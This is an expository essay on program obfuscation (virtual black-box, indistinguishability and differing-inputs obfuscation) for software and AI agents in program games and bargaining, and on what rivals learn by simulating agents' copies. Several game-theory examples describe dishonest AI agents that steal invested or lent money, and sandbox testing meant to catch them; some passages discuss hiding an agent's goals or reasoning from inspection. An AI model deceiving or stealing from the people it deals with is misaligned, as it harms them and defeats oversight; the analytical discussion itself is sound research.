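Suppose Alice releases several agents and wants them to cooperate only with one another. She puts the same secrets α and β in each agent and has it answer β when run on α. When one of her agents meets an opponent, it runs the opponent's program on α and cooperates only if the answer is β. In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, two of Alice's agents get 2 each, while an outsider who fails the test gets at most 1.

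Bob obtains an obfuscated copy of one of these agents and wraps it in a short program of his own:

```
if input is a program: defect
else: return alice_copy(input)
```

Alice's agent runs Bob's program on α, a random string rather than a program. Bob's program passes α to the copy, which returns β, so Alice's agent cooperates. In the real game, Bob's program receives Alice's agent and defects. Bob gets 3 and Alice gets 0, although Bob never learns α or β.

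If Alice had kept her agents on her own server, Bob's program would have to produce β unaided, and q earlier queries would help with probability of only about q/2<sup>k</sup>. This assumes his program can't contact her server during the test, since it could then forward the question and pass on the answer.

Better obfuscation wouldn't protect Alice. Even if her agent were a perfect black box that hid α and β, Bob could wrap it in the same way and the wrapped program would still pass the test. Passing proves only that the opponent has access to one of Alice's agents, which doesn't guarantee how the opponent will move.

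CliqueBot is safe from this trick because a wrapped copy has a different text. Alice could get the same protection without identical agents by digitally signing each of her files. Her agents would contain only the public key for checking signatures, and she would keep the signing key. Bob's wrapper would then have no valid signature, and if he submitted a signed file unchanged, it would play as Alice wrote it. Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot needs neither identical text nor signatures. It contains no secret and cooperates according to how its opponent moves, so a copy gives Bob no advantage.

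### How far the theorem reaches

Weakening the definition doesn't help much. Barak and colleagues show that their programs defeat an obfuscator with unlimited computing time, and one that only has to hide a single bit chosen in advance. The programs also defeat an obfuscator that makes mistakes, provided the chance of a mistake on each input is negligible. Barak and colleagues left open the case where the obfuscated program only has to agree with the original on most inputs of some specified kind, such as random ones.

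If factoring large numbers is hard, the impossibility result extends to simpler programs, because the counterexample can be written as a threshold circuit of constant depth. Each gate in such a circuit checks whether enough of its inputs are on, much as a simple artificial neuron does, so an owner could not avoid the theorem by restricting agents to neural networks with a fixed number of layers.

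Another hope was to make the obfuscated program a quantum state, which its holder could use but not freely inspect. *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (Alagic, Brakerski and colleagues, 2020) proved that this also fails if quantum computers can't solve learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving a large system of linear equations in which every equation is slightly wrong. Newer encryption methods let the attacker compute on encrypted data without help, so the paper's counterexample doesn't need the gate service and is simpler than the original.

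All these results concern obfuscators that must work for every program. An owner only needs one that works for a particular agent, and VBB obfuscation is possible for some kinds of program.

The easiest programs to obfuscate are those whose whole behaviour anyone can work out from queries. Barak and colleagues point out that the obfuscator can learn the function by querying it and write a new program from the results. For the seller agent, the obfuscator would make ten queries and output a program that accepts any offer of at least 400. The new program omits the cost model but shows the reserve, which a rival could have found with ten queries anyway. *Towards a Theory of Special-Purpose Program Obfuscation* (Asghar, Galbraith and colleagues, 2020) uses the same example of a secret threshold to show that there are some secrets no obfuscator can protect.

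### Password checks and compute-and-compare programs

A password check outputs 1 on a single secret input and 0 on every other. Cryptographers call this a *point function* and can obfuscate it under several assumptions. The familiar approach is to store a hash, which is a scrambled version of the password, and compare it with the hash of whatever the user types. Someone who reads the file can only test guesses, which they could also do with query access.

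*Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE* (Wichs and Zirdelis, 2017) extended this to a much larger class. A compute-and-compare program applies an efficient function f to its input and outputs 1 if the result equals a target y, and 0 otherwise. A variant outputs a stored message when the comparison succeeds. If LWE is hard, the obfuscated file reveals nothing about f or y, so long as y is very hard to predict even for someone who knows f. This guarantee is weaker than the original definition because it covers programs drawn at random from a suitable distribution, not every program P.

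To anyone who can't predict y, such a program appears to always output 0. The University of Toronto's *Lecture 9* concludes that the simulator doesn't need query access, since it can answer every query with 0 itself. Wichs and Zirdelis admit that it may look strange to protect a program whose users never see it do anything. The protection is useful because some people know enough about y to get a 1, and the security is meant for everyone else.

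An agent could use this for a narrow task. For example, a buyer might want an unannounced component with a random 128-bit serial code without letting competitors know. Its agent could compare the serial code in each offer with the hidden target and reveal a contact address if they match. A seller who has the component knows the code and gets the address, while a competitor sees an agent that never responds. If the component were one of a million in a public catalogue, a competitor could try them all. The method can't protect the seller agent's reserve price either, because 625 of the 1,024 possible offers produce an acceptance.

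C and D from the impossibility proof both belong to this class. C compares its input with α and releases the message β. D runs its input program on α and compares the output with β. By the theorem of Wichs and Zirdelis, an obfuscator can therefore hide either of them alone, and it fails only when the attacker has both. Wichs and Zirdelis don't state this, but it follows from the definitions. The failure is consistent with their condition on y, because someone who knows α and has a working copy of C can predict β perfectly.

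These narrow obfuscators are still in use. *Towards Simple and Useful One-Time Programs in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2026) relies on one for *conjunctions*, programs that check whether certain bits of the input have certain secret values. *Quantum Cryptomania with Classical Communication without One-Way Functions* (2026) defines VBB for password checks against quantum adversaries, but its definition covers only a single obfuscated program, so it does not guarantee security against someone who collects several.

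### Idealised models

Cryptographers have also proved that VBB obfuscation is possible for all circuits in imaginary settings where everyone can use an incorruptible outside device. *On Obfuscation with Random Oracles* (2015) reports such proofs for close variants of the first general-purpose candidate obfuscator, where the device does the candidate's algebra. *The Pseudorandom Oracle Model and Ideal Obfuscation*, a talk abstract from MIT CSAIL, describes a later construction by Jain, Lin, Luo and Wichs. Their device stores keys for pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. A user deposits a key and receives a handle, and anyone with the handle can use the device to evaluate the function but can't get the key.

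This does not contradict the impossibility proof, which covers only ordinary circuits with no access to the device. The obfuscated file has to call the device to work, so D can't run the obfuscated C. Bob can't work through C's gates under encryption either, because some of the steps happen inside the device.

The talk abstract presents the result as heuristic evidence that most natural security goals of ideal obfuscation are achievable in practice. It also suggests interpreting the device as simple secure hardware, which would give an owner who could rely on it a stronger guarantee than mathematics alone provides. But if Alice's agent in the secret-test example can use the hardware when it runs its opponent, Bob's wrapped copy works again.

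### Are the counterexamples contrived?

Barak and colleagues call the unobfuscatable programs "somewhat contrived". Nobody would build a pricing agent that outputs its own source code when given a particular input string, so an owner could reasonably conclude that ordinary agents are safe.

Part of their answer is that the peculiar part can be built into something that looks normal. They construct a digital signature scheme that is secure by the usual standard but reveals its key to anyone who has the signing program. Each signature has three parts: an ordinary signature, the output of an unobfuscatable program on the same message, and the signing key masked with a secret string from that program. Signatures alone aren't enough to remove the mask, but anyone with the signing program, however well obfuscated, can reconstruct the unobfuscatable part, recover the mask and read the key. They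 do the same for encryption and pseudorandom functions. So no method can safely obfuscate every secure signature scheme, and the owner of an agent that signs contracts would need an argument about its particular scheme. But these schemes are contrived as well, so the objection still applies to schemes that people actually use.

Goldwasser and Kalai (2005) addressed the objection in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*. They observed that an attacker almost always knows something besides the obfuscated file, and that a useful definition should give the same extra information to both A and S. In one example, Alice gives her assistant Bob an obfuscated program that contains her key and decrypts only her messages about travel. A month later she gives him another one for messages about recruiting. Both programs contain the same key, and a guarantee for each one separately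 doesn't cover the pair. An owner who released an updated version of an agent every month would be in Alice's position.

Under this stricter definition, Goldwasser and Kalai found natural programs that nobody can obfuscate. One kind answers a request only if it comes with a valid proof of entitlement, as when an authority signs a certificate only for a user who can show a matching secret. For the hardest class of such proofs, no obfuscator works if the protected function is pseudorandom or is a secure encryption or signature algorithm, even when the extra information is unrelated to the particular program. An agent that deals only with holders of a credential is close to this kind of program. Goldwasser and Kalai also showed that any obfuscator that works for password checks without extra information still works when the extra information is independent of the password.

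*The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) removed the restriction to programs that check proofs. The result covers any family of programs with *super-polynomial pseudo-entropy*, including all pseudorandom functions. This property roughly means that nobody with limited computing time can tell the programs' outputs on a suitable set of inputs from highly random data. VBB with extra information is impossible for all of these families if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists. iO guarantees only that programs of the same size that compute the same function look alike once obfuscated.

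One version of the proof uses *witness encryption*, which locks a message so that only someone with the solution to a stated puzzle can open it. The puzzle here is to produce a program, no longer than Alice's obfuscated file, that matches her agent on a published list of inputs and outputs. The file itself is a solution, so anyone who has it can open the message. Someone with only query access sees outputs that look random, and random data has no short description, so they can't find a short program that produces them. If the message is a secret about the agent, the file's holder learns something that query access doesn't reveal.

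This attack needs a helper who already knows the secret and has locked it up, so it is a limited threat to a careful owner. The other version of the proof has no helper, and the extra information is an obfuscated program that somebody publishes before Alice chooses her agent. The program takes any agent as input, runs it on a fixed list of inputs, and outputs a keyed fingerprint of the results. A rival needs Alice's file to compute her agent's fingerprint, because query access isn't enough. That breaks the definition, but the proof gives no method for getting a cost model from the fingerprint.

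The original definition guarantees that a simulator exists for each adversary but gives no way to find it. A more convincing guarantee would provide one universal simulator that works for any adversary whose code it receives. Bitansky and colleagues also prove that this guarantee is equivalent to security with extra information, so the same families of programs rule it out.

Many agents do not belong to these families. The seller agent doesn't, because ten queries reveal everything it does. But an agent that must randomise and draws its random choices from a pseudorandom function with a hidden key probably does. Agents in program games often have good reason to randomise, so the objection that only strange programs are affected is weaker for them than for most software.

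Asghar and colleagues propose a weaker guarantee, in which the owner names one *asset* to protect. The obfuscator is secure if no efficient attacker who has the file can output the asset with more than negligible probability. This avoids the impossibility proof and suits an owner with one valuable algorithm. It doesn't work well for the seller agent, because the asset must be hard to guess, and a supplier's price below 400 is easy to guess. Barak and colleagues suggested keeping the obfuscator general-purpose and weakening the guarantee to iO, which their impossibility proof does not rule out.

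## Indistinguishability obfuscation and what it hides about an agent

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) guarantees that if two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody with limited computing time can tell which of them an obfuscated file came from. Virtual black-box obfuscation instead compares someone who holds an obfuscated file with someone who can only run the program. Jain, Lin and Sahai show in *Indistinguishability obfuscation* how to achieve iO under well-studied assumptions, but it is still far too slow for practical use.

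### The definition

Barak and colleagues define iO for circuits. The first two conditions on an obfuscator O carry over from VBB: O(C) has the same outputs as C and is at most polynomially larger. Condition 3 is new. For every efficient adversary A there is a negligible function α such that, for any two functionally equivalent circuits C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub> of the same size k,

|Pr[A(O(C<sub>1</sub>)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C<sub>2</sub>)) = 1]| ≤ α(k).

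As in the VBB definition, A reads a file and answers 0 or 1, but there is no simulator with query access. *New Negative Results on Differing-Inputs Obfuscation* (Bellare, Stepanovs and Waters, 2016) uses a version in which whoever picks the two programs may also give A any notes about them, including their full source code. Even a rival who has read both programs can't tell which one is in the file. Newer definitions, such as the one in *Advanced Crypto Lecture 19* (Block, 2026), give O a separate security parameter, so the owner of a very small program can still choose strong protection.

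### An obfuscator that works but takes too long

One simple method satisfies condition 3 perfectly. It replaces the program with the smallest circuit that has the same outputs, choosing the first in alphabetical order if several are equally small. Two equivalent programs therefore produce identical obfuscated files, which A cannot tell apart.

The seller agent from earlier, which accepts any offer of at least 400 out of 1,024, is small enough to do by hand. Subtract 1 from the offer and write the result as ten binary digits, x<sub>9</sub> down to x<sub>0</sub>. The agent accepts exactly when the following is true:

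x<sub>9</sub> or (x<sub>8</sub> and x<sub>7</sub> and (x<sub>6</sub> or x<sub>5</sub> or x<sub>4</sub> or (x<sub>3</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>0</sub>)))

This takes nine two-input gates. No circuit can use fewer, because the output depends on all ten digits and each gate merges only two wires into one. Anyone can read the reserve of 400 off this formula, but the supplier's price of 310 does not appear in it.

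For larger programs the method requires searching through exponentially many circuits, so it is useless in practice. It does show that the definition of iO, unlike that of VBB, contains no contradiction. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) adds that if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, the search would be fast, so efficient iO would exist.

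The method could also reveal too much. Suppose Alice's agent makes its decisions by a long calculation, and a short rule that nobody has discovered would give the same results. The smallest circuit might reveal that rule to everyone. An efficient obfuscator can't reveal anything of this kind, because anyone with Alice's program could run the obfuscator on it and learn the same thing.

Goldwasser and Rothblum found that the smallest form of a program is easy to compute if the program is an *ordered binary decision diagram*, which reads its input bits once, in a fixed order, and branches on each. Every such diagram has a unique smallest version, so reducing it to that version is a perfect and efficient iO. The seller's threshold rule and a password check can both be written as diagrams of this kind. But the smallest diagram for a password check reveals the password, which someone with query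 access would almost never find. An obfuscator can therefore satisfy the iO definition for a class of programs and still expose a password.

### Why nothing else can hide more

A result that Goldwasser and Rothblum call *best-possible* obfuscation saves iO from this weakness. An efficient iO for general circuits hides whatever any other obfuscator hides about a program, if the owner first pads the program with enough gates that do nothing. Let O be the iO, O′ any other obfuscator, and C Alice's agent.

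1. O′(C) has the same outputs as C. Call its size s.
2. Alice pads C until it also has size s. The result, Pad(C), is functionally equivalent to O′(C).
3. By the definition of iO, nobody can tell O(Pad(C)) from O(O′(C)).
4. Anyone who holds O′(C) can run O on it and obtain O(O′(C)).
5. So whatever Bob can learn from O(Pad(C)), he could also have learned from O′(C). If O′ hides a secret, O(Pad(C)) hides it as well.

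Step 4 fails for the smallest-circuit method, because Bob can't run an obfuscator that takes exponential time.

Alice doesn't have to run O′ or know how it works. She only has to pad her agent to the size of the program O′ would produce. In practice she doesn't know that size either, so she pads as much as she can tolerate, which makes the file larger and slower.

The password check illustrates the theorem. If learning with errors is hard, the obfuscator of Wichs and Zirdelis hides the unpredictable target of a compute-and-compare program. A suitably padded iO must then hide it too, even though targets and passwords don't appear in its definition. The same iO would protect the buyer's agent that looks for a component with a secret 128-bit serial code.

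The theorem guarantees only that iO does as well as any alternative, and for some programs every alternative is poor. The guarantee also depends on rivals having limited computing time. Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that if an efficient iO for even very simple logical formulas could withstand unlimited computing power, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

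### What the buyer learns from the seller agent

Two versions of the seller agent can have the same policy but different code. One adds 310 for the supplier to 90 for everything else and compares the offer with the total. The other compares the offer with 400, which is written into its code, and contains no costs. If the owner pads both to the same size, a buyer can't tell an obfuscated copy of one from an obfuscated copy of the other, so the file can't help the buyer work out the supplier's price. The buyer can still learn from the policy that the reserve is 400 and guess that the supplier charges less than that. No obfuscator can prevent this, because any program with this policy reveals the reserve.

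With an agent this simple, the owner could just delete the cost model and publish the other version. iO becomes useful when the owner can't find the clean version, because the theorem requires only that one exists within the padded size. A clean version always exists for an agent with few possible inputs. A table of answers to all 1,024 offers takes 1,024 bits, or 128 bytes, and contains only the policy. If the owner pads the agent to the size of a circuit that looks up answers in this table, iO hides everything about how the agent reaches its answers, including any search it performs, goal it pursues or shortcut it takes.

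The table grows quickly as the agent takes more inputs. If the agent also took a quantity between 1 and 1,024, the table would need about 131 kilobytes, which is still practical. With six such numbers, it would need 144 petabytes. An agent that reads messages in ordinary language has far more possible inputs than that, so its owner has to hope that some smaller program implements the same policy and reveals less.

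*Obfuscation* (Vitalik, 2026) sums up iO as "hiding the code, not the data". That slogan needs care, because the seller agent's program stores both 310 and 400 as data, and iO hides only one of them. iO hides a number only if the owner could change it without changing any output. If the agent took the supplier's current price as an input and added 90 to it, a buyer could find the 90 by varying that price, and iO would no longer protect it.

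The length of the obfuscated file can also reveal roughly how large the original program was, because condition 3 covers only programs of equal size. An unusually long pricing agent suggests an elaborate cost model. If the program is padded, a rival learns only an upper limit, since a program padded to a million gates might have started with a thousand. For programs that are not circuits, Jain and colleagues also require equal running times.

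### Programs that differ a little

A secret can fall outside the guarantee in two ways. The first is that every equivalent program exposes it, as with the reserve price or, in an extreme case, the unobfuscatable programs of Barak and colleagues. An iO of such a program may exist, but it would not hide the secret.

The other is that the versions an owner wants to make indistinguishable have different policies. The definition then guarantees nothing directly, even if they differ on only one input. *On Extractability Obfuscation*, by Boyle, Chung and Pass, shows that it can still protect the owner indirectly. Suppose one version of Alice's agent gives a discount to anyone who presents a particular 128-bit coupon code, and another version gives no discounts. The agent stores only a hash of the coupon code, so even its source doesn't reveal the coupon code. Suppose also that Bob can tell the two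 obfuscated files apart with an advantage of ten percentage points.

You can build a third program that honours the coupon only if the code lies in the upper half of all possible codes. If the real code is in the upper half, this program is equivalent to the one with the discount; otherwise it is equivalent to the one without. iO makes the equivalent pair indistinguishable, so nearly all of Bob's advantage must come from comparing the third program with the remaining one. Running Bob's method many times on fresh copies shows which comparison that is, and therefore which half contains the code. After 128 halvings you have the whole code. Bob can therefore tell the files apart only if someone can find the coupon, which is infeasible if the hash is secure.

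The same argument works when the versions differ on polynomially many inputs. It does not apply to two sellers with reserves of 400 and 401, because they differ only on an offer of 400, which anyone can find.

This matters most for agents built from neural networks. A network's owner can reorder its hidden units, or add units that affect nothing, without changing its outputs, and iO hides which of these versions the owner started with. But an owner is more likely to worry about what the weights reveal about the training data, or about where the network makes mistakes. To hide that, the owner would need a program that reveals less but has exactly the same outputs. Pruning (deleting small weights), quantisation (rounding weights) and distillation (training a smaller network to imitate the larger one) are the usual ways to simplify a network, but they all change some outputs. If the simplified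 network differs from the original on one input in a thousand, a rival will find a difference after about a thousand random tries, so the coupon argument fails too.

An exact equivalent that reveals less may still exist, and the iO version would then reveal no more than that equivalent does, but the owner has no way to know whether there is one. It is safer to simplify the network first, obfuscate the simplified copy, and trade with that. The obfuscated file would reveal nothing that the simplified copy wouldn't reveal without obfuscation. The owner has to accept whatever changes in behaviour the simplification causes.

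### Differing-inputs obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a stronger notion, *differing-inputs obfuscation* (diO). It requires the obfuscated versions of two programs to look alike even if the programs disagree on some inputs, as long as nobody can feasibly find such an input. Boyle and colleagues study the same idea under the name extractability obfuscation.

Suppose Alice's agent drops its reserve to a secret emergency price of 350 when an offer carries her digital signature, and each signed offer includes a 128-bit order number. A version with an emergency price of 300 would behave differently on too many inputs for the result about coupons to apply, but a buyer would have to forge Alice's signature to find even one of them. diO would therefore hide the emergency price from every buyer who had never seen a signed offer.

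*On the Implausibility of Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Extractable Witness Encryption*, by Garg, Gentry and colleagues, gives a reason to doubt that diO exists in general. Its example uses two programs. One always outputs 0, and the other outputs 1 if its input is a message with a valid signature and 0 otherwise. Somebody publishes a third program, also obfuscated, that contains the signing key. It takes any program as input, hashes that program's text, signs the hash, runs the program on the signed hash, and returns the one-bit answer. Bob runs it on his file, which is an obfuscated copy of one of the first two programs. The answer is 1 if his file checks signatures and 0 if it always outputs 0.

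Bob still seems unable to forge a signature, because each run gives him only one bit that depends on a fresh signature. If he can't forge one, he can tell the files apart without being able to find an input on which they differ, and diO fails. But this requires an obfuscator that can hide the signing key inside the helper program. Garg and colleagues couldn't prove that one exists. They trusted this assumption more than general diO because anyone could check a successful attack on it, and they knew of none.

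Helpers like this are plausible where agents trade programs. A registry could sign each agent's file, test-run the file on that signature and publish the answer. This would give Bob the same bit, even if the registry kept its code on its own server.

Bellare and colleagues later replaced the special assumption with more standard ones. They showed that if some one-way functions take nearly exponential time to break, a strong form of diO is impossible for Turing machines, which accept inputs of any length. To rule out ordinary diO for Turing machines, they also had to assume that a strong form of iO exists. Their attack doesn't work if the programs have a fixed maximum input length, or if the extra information is shorter than the programs themselves. Many agents have a fixed maximum input length, so this result doesn't settle whether obfuscation can hide Alice's emergency price.

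Garg and colleagues think diO may still hold in particular cases, but each use needs its own argument. Ishai, Pandey and Sahai, in *Public-Coin Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Its Applications*, study a restricted version in which the differing input must be hard to find even for someone who sees all the random choices used to generate the two programs. This restriction excludes the helper with a hidden signing key. It also excludes Alice's emergency price, because the random choices that produced her keys would reveal her signing key.

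### How iO can protect a key that the agent uses

Amit Sahai and Brent Waters made plain iO much more useful by combining it with a *puncturable* pseudorandom function. An ordinary key K lets its holder compute F<sub>K</sub>(x) for every x. From K, the owner can derive a punctured key K{x*} that gives the same values everywhere except at one chosen point x*. To someone who holds only K{x*}, the value F<sub>K</sub>(x*) looks random.

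Suppose the seller agent confirms each accepted offer with a 128-bit code, F<sub>K</sub>(offer). The warehouse also holds the key K and ships the item only if the buyer presents a valid code. (A real system would add an order number so that nobody could reuse a code.) A buyer who has the obfuscated agent can get the code for 400 by offering 400, but wants the code for 399.

1. The real agent contains K, but it never computes a code for an offer below 400.
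2. Imagine a second agent that contains K{399} instead. It gives the same output on all 1,024 offers.
3. If the owner has padded both to the same size, iO makes their files indistinguishable.
4. A buyer with the second agent can't produce the code for 399, even after extracting the punctured key, except by a guess that succeeds with probability of about 1 in 2<sup>128</sup>.
5. So a buyer with the real agent can't do it either. Whoever set up the comparison knows K and can check the buyer's answer, so any noticeable difference in success would tell the two files apart.

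The same steps work for each of the 399 offers that the agent refuses. Nobody has to build the second agent, because the proof requires only that it exists. The buyer can still run the file to obtain every code that the policy allows.

Sahai and Waters applied the idea to digital signatures, in a scheme that *Fully Secure and Fast Signing from Obfuscation* (2022) summarises. The signature on a message m is F<sub>K</sub>(m), and the public verification key is an obfuscated program that contains K and checks signatures. The program applies a one-way function f to both the submitted signature and the correct one, then compares the results. The proof replaces K with a key punctured at the forger's target message and writes f of the correct signature into the program, so that it can still check signatures on that message. The replacement changes no output, so iO conceals it. Since the correct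 signature now looks random, a forger would have to invert f. The proof covers forgers who choose their target message before they see the program.

An agent that signs contracts needs the signing key itself. Bellare and colleagues use the same ingredients to build a signature scheme whose owner can puncture the signing key at one message, and the punctured key still produces the original signature on every other message. With such a scheme, the five steps above also show that the seller agent's file won't help a buyer forge a signed sale at 399. The choice of scheme matters, since Barak and colleagues constructed one whose key anyone can recover from any signing program.

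### Which of an agent's secrets resemble a key

Puncturing suits the signing key because the key is long and random, and because the owner can remove the part a thief would want without changing what the agent does. The owner can sort the other secrets by checking, for each one, whether some program of the padded size has exactly the same policy and doesn't expose the secret.

| Secret | Does iO hide it? |
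|---|---|
| Cost model behind the 400 | Yes |
| Order of a network's hidden units | Yes |
| Signing key | Yes, with a scheme that allows puncturing, but a rival can still collect signatures the policy allows |
| Secret 128-bit serial code that a buyer's agent looks for | Yes, if learning with errors is hard |
| Reserve price, or the size of threat an agent gives in to | No |
| Mistakes on inputs that a rival can find | No |
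| Reason for those mistakes, such as a step limit N | Yes if the inputs are few enough for a table, otherwise no guarantee |
| Training data or goals that a network's weights reveal | No guarantee |
| Emergency price behind a signature | No guarantee from iO, though diO would hide it |

A reserve price differs from a cryptographic key because it has only 1,024 possible values, and an agent that didn't contain the reserve price of 400 in some form would accept different offers.

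It is harder to say whether iO hides an agent's tendency to make mistakes. If a rounding error makes the seller agent accept an offer of 40, correcting it would change the agent's policy, so an obfuscator must preserve the mistake. The cause of the mistake is a separate secret. Knowing it, like knowing the step limit N, would let a buyer choose inputs that the agent mishandles instead of searching for them. This helps little against an agent with 1,024 possible inputs, since the buyer can try them all. It helps much more against an agent that reads long messages, and for such an agent nobody knows whether iO hides the cause.

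## What a rival learns by running an agent it cannot read

Perfect obfuscation would prevent a rival who holds an agent's file from learning anything from the code beyond what running it would show. The rival could still learn a lot by running the file on its own machine, as often as it likes and in situations it has made up, without the owner ever finding out.

A live encounter gives an agent some protection. A buyer who wants to test a seller has to make real offers, and a blackmailer who wants to know how large a threat will work has to make real threats. An agent that notices the threats growing can break off contact. A rival with a copy of the agent can test invented threats on it without that risk. If the agent gives in once the threatened loss passes some threshold of up to £1 billion, 30 runs are enough to find the threshold to the nearest pound.

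### Ten runs and the gains from trade

A buyer who holds a copy of the seller agent can find its reserve price of 400 in ten runs. Suppose the buyer values the item at 900. Any price between 400 and 900 leaves both sides better off, and a price of 650 would give each a gain of 250. Because the buyer knows the reserve price, it offers 400 and keeps the full gain of 500.

The effect on trade in general is less one-sided. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* points out that in ordinary bargaining neither side knows whether any price would suit both, so some good deals fail. Suppose a buyer who values an item at 900 can make one final offer and thinks every reserve from 1 to 1,024 is equally likely. An offer of p succeeds with probability p/1,024 and then gains the buyer 900 − p, so the best offer is 450. A buyer with a copy of each seller's agent instead offers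 exactly the reserve whenever it is below 900.

| | Chance of a sale | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer has no copy and offers 450 | 44% | 197.8 | 98.7 | 296.4 |
| Buyer finds the reserve first | 88% | 395.1 | 0 | 395.1 |

The copies double the number of sales and raise the total gains by a third, but the sellers get none of it.

An owner who expects buyers to probe the agent shouldn't put the real reserve in it, because buyers will find any threshold and offer exactly that. Suppose the real reserve is 400 and buyers' valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere from 1 to 1,024. A threshold of t earns the owner t − 400 with probability (1,025 − t)/1,024. The average profit is highest at a threshold of 712, at 95.4 per buyer, while a threshold of 400 earns nothing. The higher threshold loses every buyer who values the item at between 401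 and 711, even though both sides could have gained from a sale. The owner also has to resist sending an agent with a lower threshold after buyers walk away, or buyers will learn to wait.

### Finding the program that an agent treats best

In a program game, the agent's input is the rival's program. Bob can therefore test many candidate programs on his copy of Alice's agent and submit the one that does best. The game of chicken shows the advantage this gives him. Two drivers head towards each other, and each most wants to go straight while the other swerves. In the table, Alice's payoff comes first.

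| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Alice goes straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If neither driver knows anything about the other, each may go straight half the time. They then crash in one game out of four and average 1.5 each.

Suppose Alice's agent runs whatever program it meets and makes the best reply to it. When Bob tests a program that always swerves, the agent goes straight and he would get 1. When he tests one that always goes straight, the agent swerves and he would get 3, so he submits the second program. Bob has learned from two runs that he can have what game theorists call a first-mover advantage, in which he settles on a move and Alice has to adapt to it.

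Alice could have the advantage instead. If her agent always goes straight, Bob learns from his tests that no program makes it swerve, so his best choice is to swerve, and Alice gets 3. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) point out in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* that if someone pays one driver to simulate the other, the only remaining equilibrium is the one in which the simulated driver goes straight. The advantage thus goes to the owner whose program doesn't react to the other's, and being able to simulate can be a handicap. But both owners can work this out, and if both agents always go straight, each owner gets 0.

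Alice does better with an agent that runs Bob's program and copies its move. The ε-grounded FairBot is an agent of this kind. If Bob's program goes straight with probability q, Bob averages 2(1 − q²), so he does best to swerve every time, and both get 2. Even if Bob tests a million candidates, he will still end up submitting the program Alice wanted. But if he submits a program that goes straight anyway, Alice's agent goes straight too and they crash.

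Testing candidates can also uncover flaws that have nothing to do with the game. Suppose Alice's copying agent gives up on slow programs after N steps and swerves, to be safe. Bob adds a pointless loop to a program that goes straight, and doubles the loop's length after each test until the agent swerves. Thirty doublings are enough to pass a billion steps. He then submits the slow program and gets 3. Obfuscation might otherwise have hidden N fairly well, but an agent that runs other people's programs reveals it. Alice can remove the incentive to submit slow programs by making her agent go straight when time runs out.

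### When simulation helps both sides

In the cases so far, either the rival or the owner has gained at the other's expense. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer also study cases where both gain. In their model, one player can give up a fixed amount of its payoff to see what the other will do, and then makes the best reply.

In the paper's main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let an AI agent from a company called Bobble invest it. An honest agent would make $50,000 for them to share equally, but a dishonest one would take all $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects to lose her money, so she keeps it in the bank. With simulation, she can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the agent in a sandbox first. If she always did this, Bobble would always be honest, and she would waste $7,000 each time. In one equilibrium, Bobble submits a dishonest agent 7% of the time, and Alice runs the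 test five times out of six and otherwise trusts the agent without testing it. She gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. There is still another equilibrium in which she keeps her money in the bank.

A cheaper test makes Bobble cheat less, but Alice tests just as often. If the test cost $1,000, Bobble would cheat 1% of the time, and Alice would still run the test five times out of six, because that rate leaves Bobble nothing to gain from cheating.

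Kovařík and colleagues prove that the same thing happens, apart from some cases with tied payoffs, in every game where both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could publicly commit to one move. If simulation takes few enough resources, these games have an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without it, so the owner of an agent should want rivals to run it.

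In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can only help the simulator. In other games it can hurt the simulator. One example has an equilibrium in which the simulator gets 2 and the other player gets 1. Once simulation is possible, the other player can switch to a move that would otherwise be unwise, knowing that the simulator will see it and adapt. The simulator then gets 1 and the other player gets 2.

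Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose two people could start a business that earns each of them 100. The second would keep the profit in an account protected by a four-letter password, which the first could try to guess. With 456,976 possible passwords and prison for a wrong guess, the first would not try. But if the first can simulate the second's choice of password, the first can learn it and steal the money, so the second refuses to start the business.

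In all these examples, only one player can simulate the other. In joint simulation, both players watch the same simulation of themselves, and neither can test the other in private. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) proves that this is equivalent to playing the game repeatedly, where the chance of another nested simulation corresponds to the chance of another round.

### Where an agent gets its random choices

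The results in the last section assume that a simulation shows the move the agent will make. If the agent randomises, whether this holds depends on where it gets its random numbers.

One option is to make the agent's random coin flips an input. The rival can then run the agent on thousands of different coin flips and see how often it makes each move, though not which move it will make in the real game. Ten thousand runs are enough to estimate each probability to within about one percentage point. If a rock-paper-scissors agent plays each move a third of the time, learning this gives the rival no advantage.

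In games about trust, an agent's ability to randomise unpredictably is a problem. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) describes a loan of $100,000 from Alice to Bob's robot. An honest robot makes each of them $20,000, and a dishonest one steals the money. Alice can pay $2,000 to learn how often the robot is honest, but not what it will do this time. She would still lend to a robot that is honest 99% of the time, since she expects to gain. Bob can therefore keep lowering the figure until it reaches 5/6 (83.3%), where her expected gain is zero. At that point she can't earn back the $2,000, so she won't pay for the test. Without the test, Bob has no reason to make the robot honest, so Alice doesn't lend.

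Cooperation becomes possible again if Alice has a safer way to lend. Suppose a safer loan earns each side only $10,000 when the robot is honest and limits a theft to $25,000, and the robot can't tell it from the usual loan. Alice prefers the safer loan once the robot's honesty falls below about 88.2%. That would cut Bob's profit, so he doesn't make the robot any less honest than that. Full trust then earns Alice about $5,900 on average, enough to pay for the test.

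Another drawback of making the coins an input is that a rival who runs the file can choose them. The owner might prefer to generate the coins inside the obfuscated program by applying a pseudorandom function with a hidden key to the rival's code. The agent's move against each opponent is then fixed, but nobody without the key can predict it.

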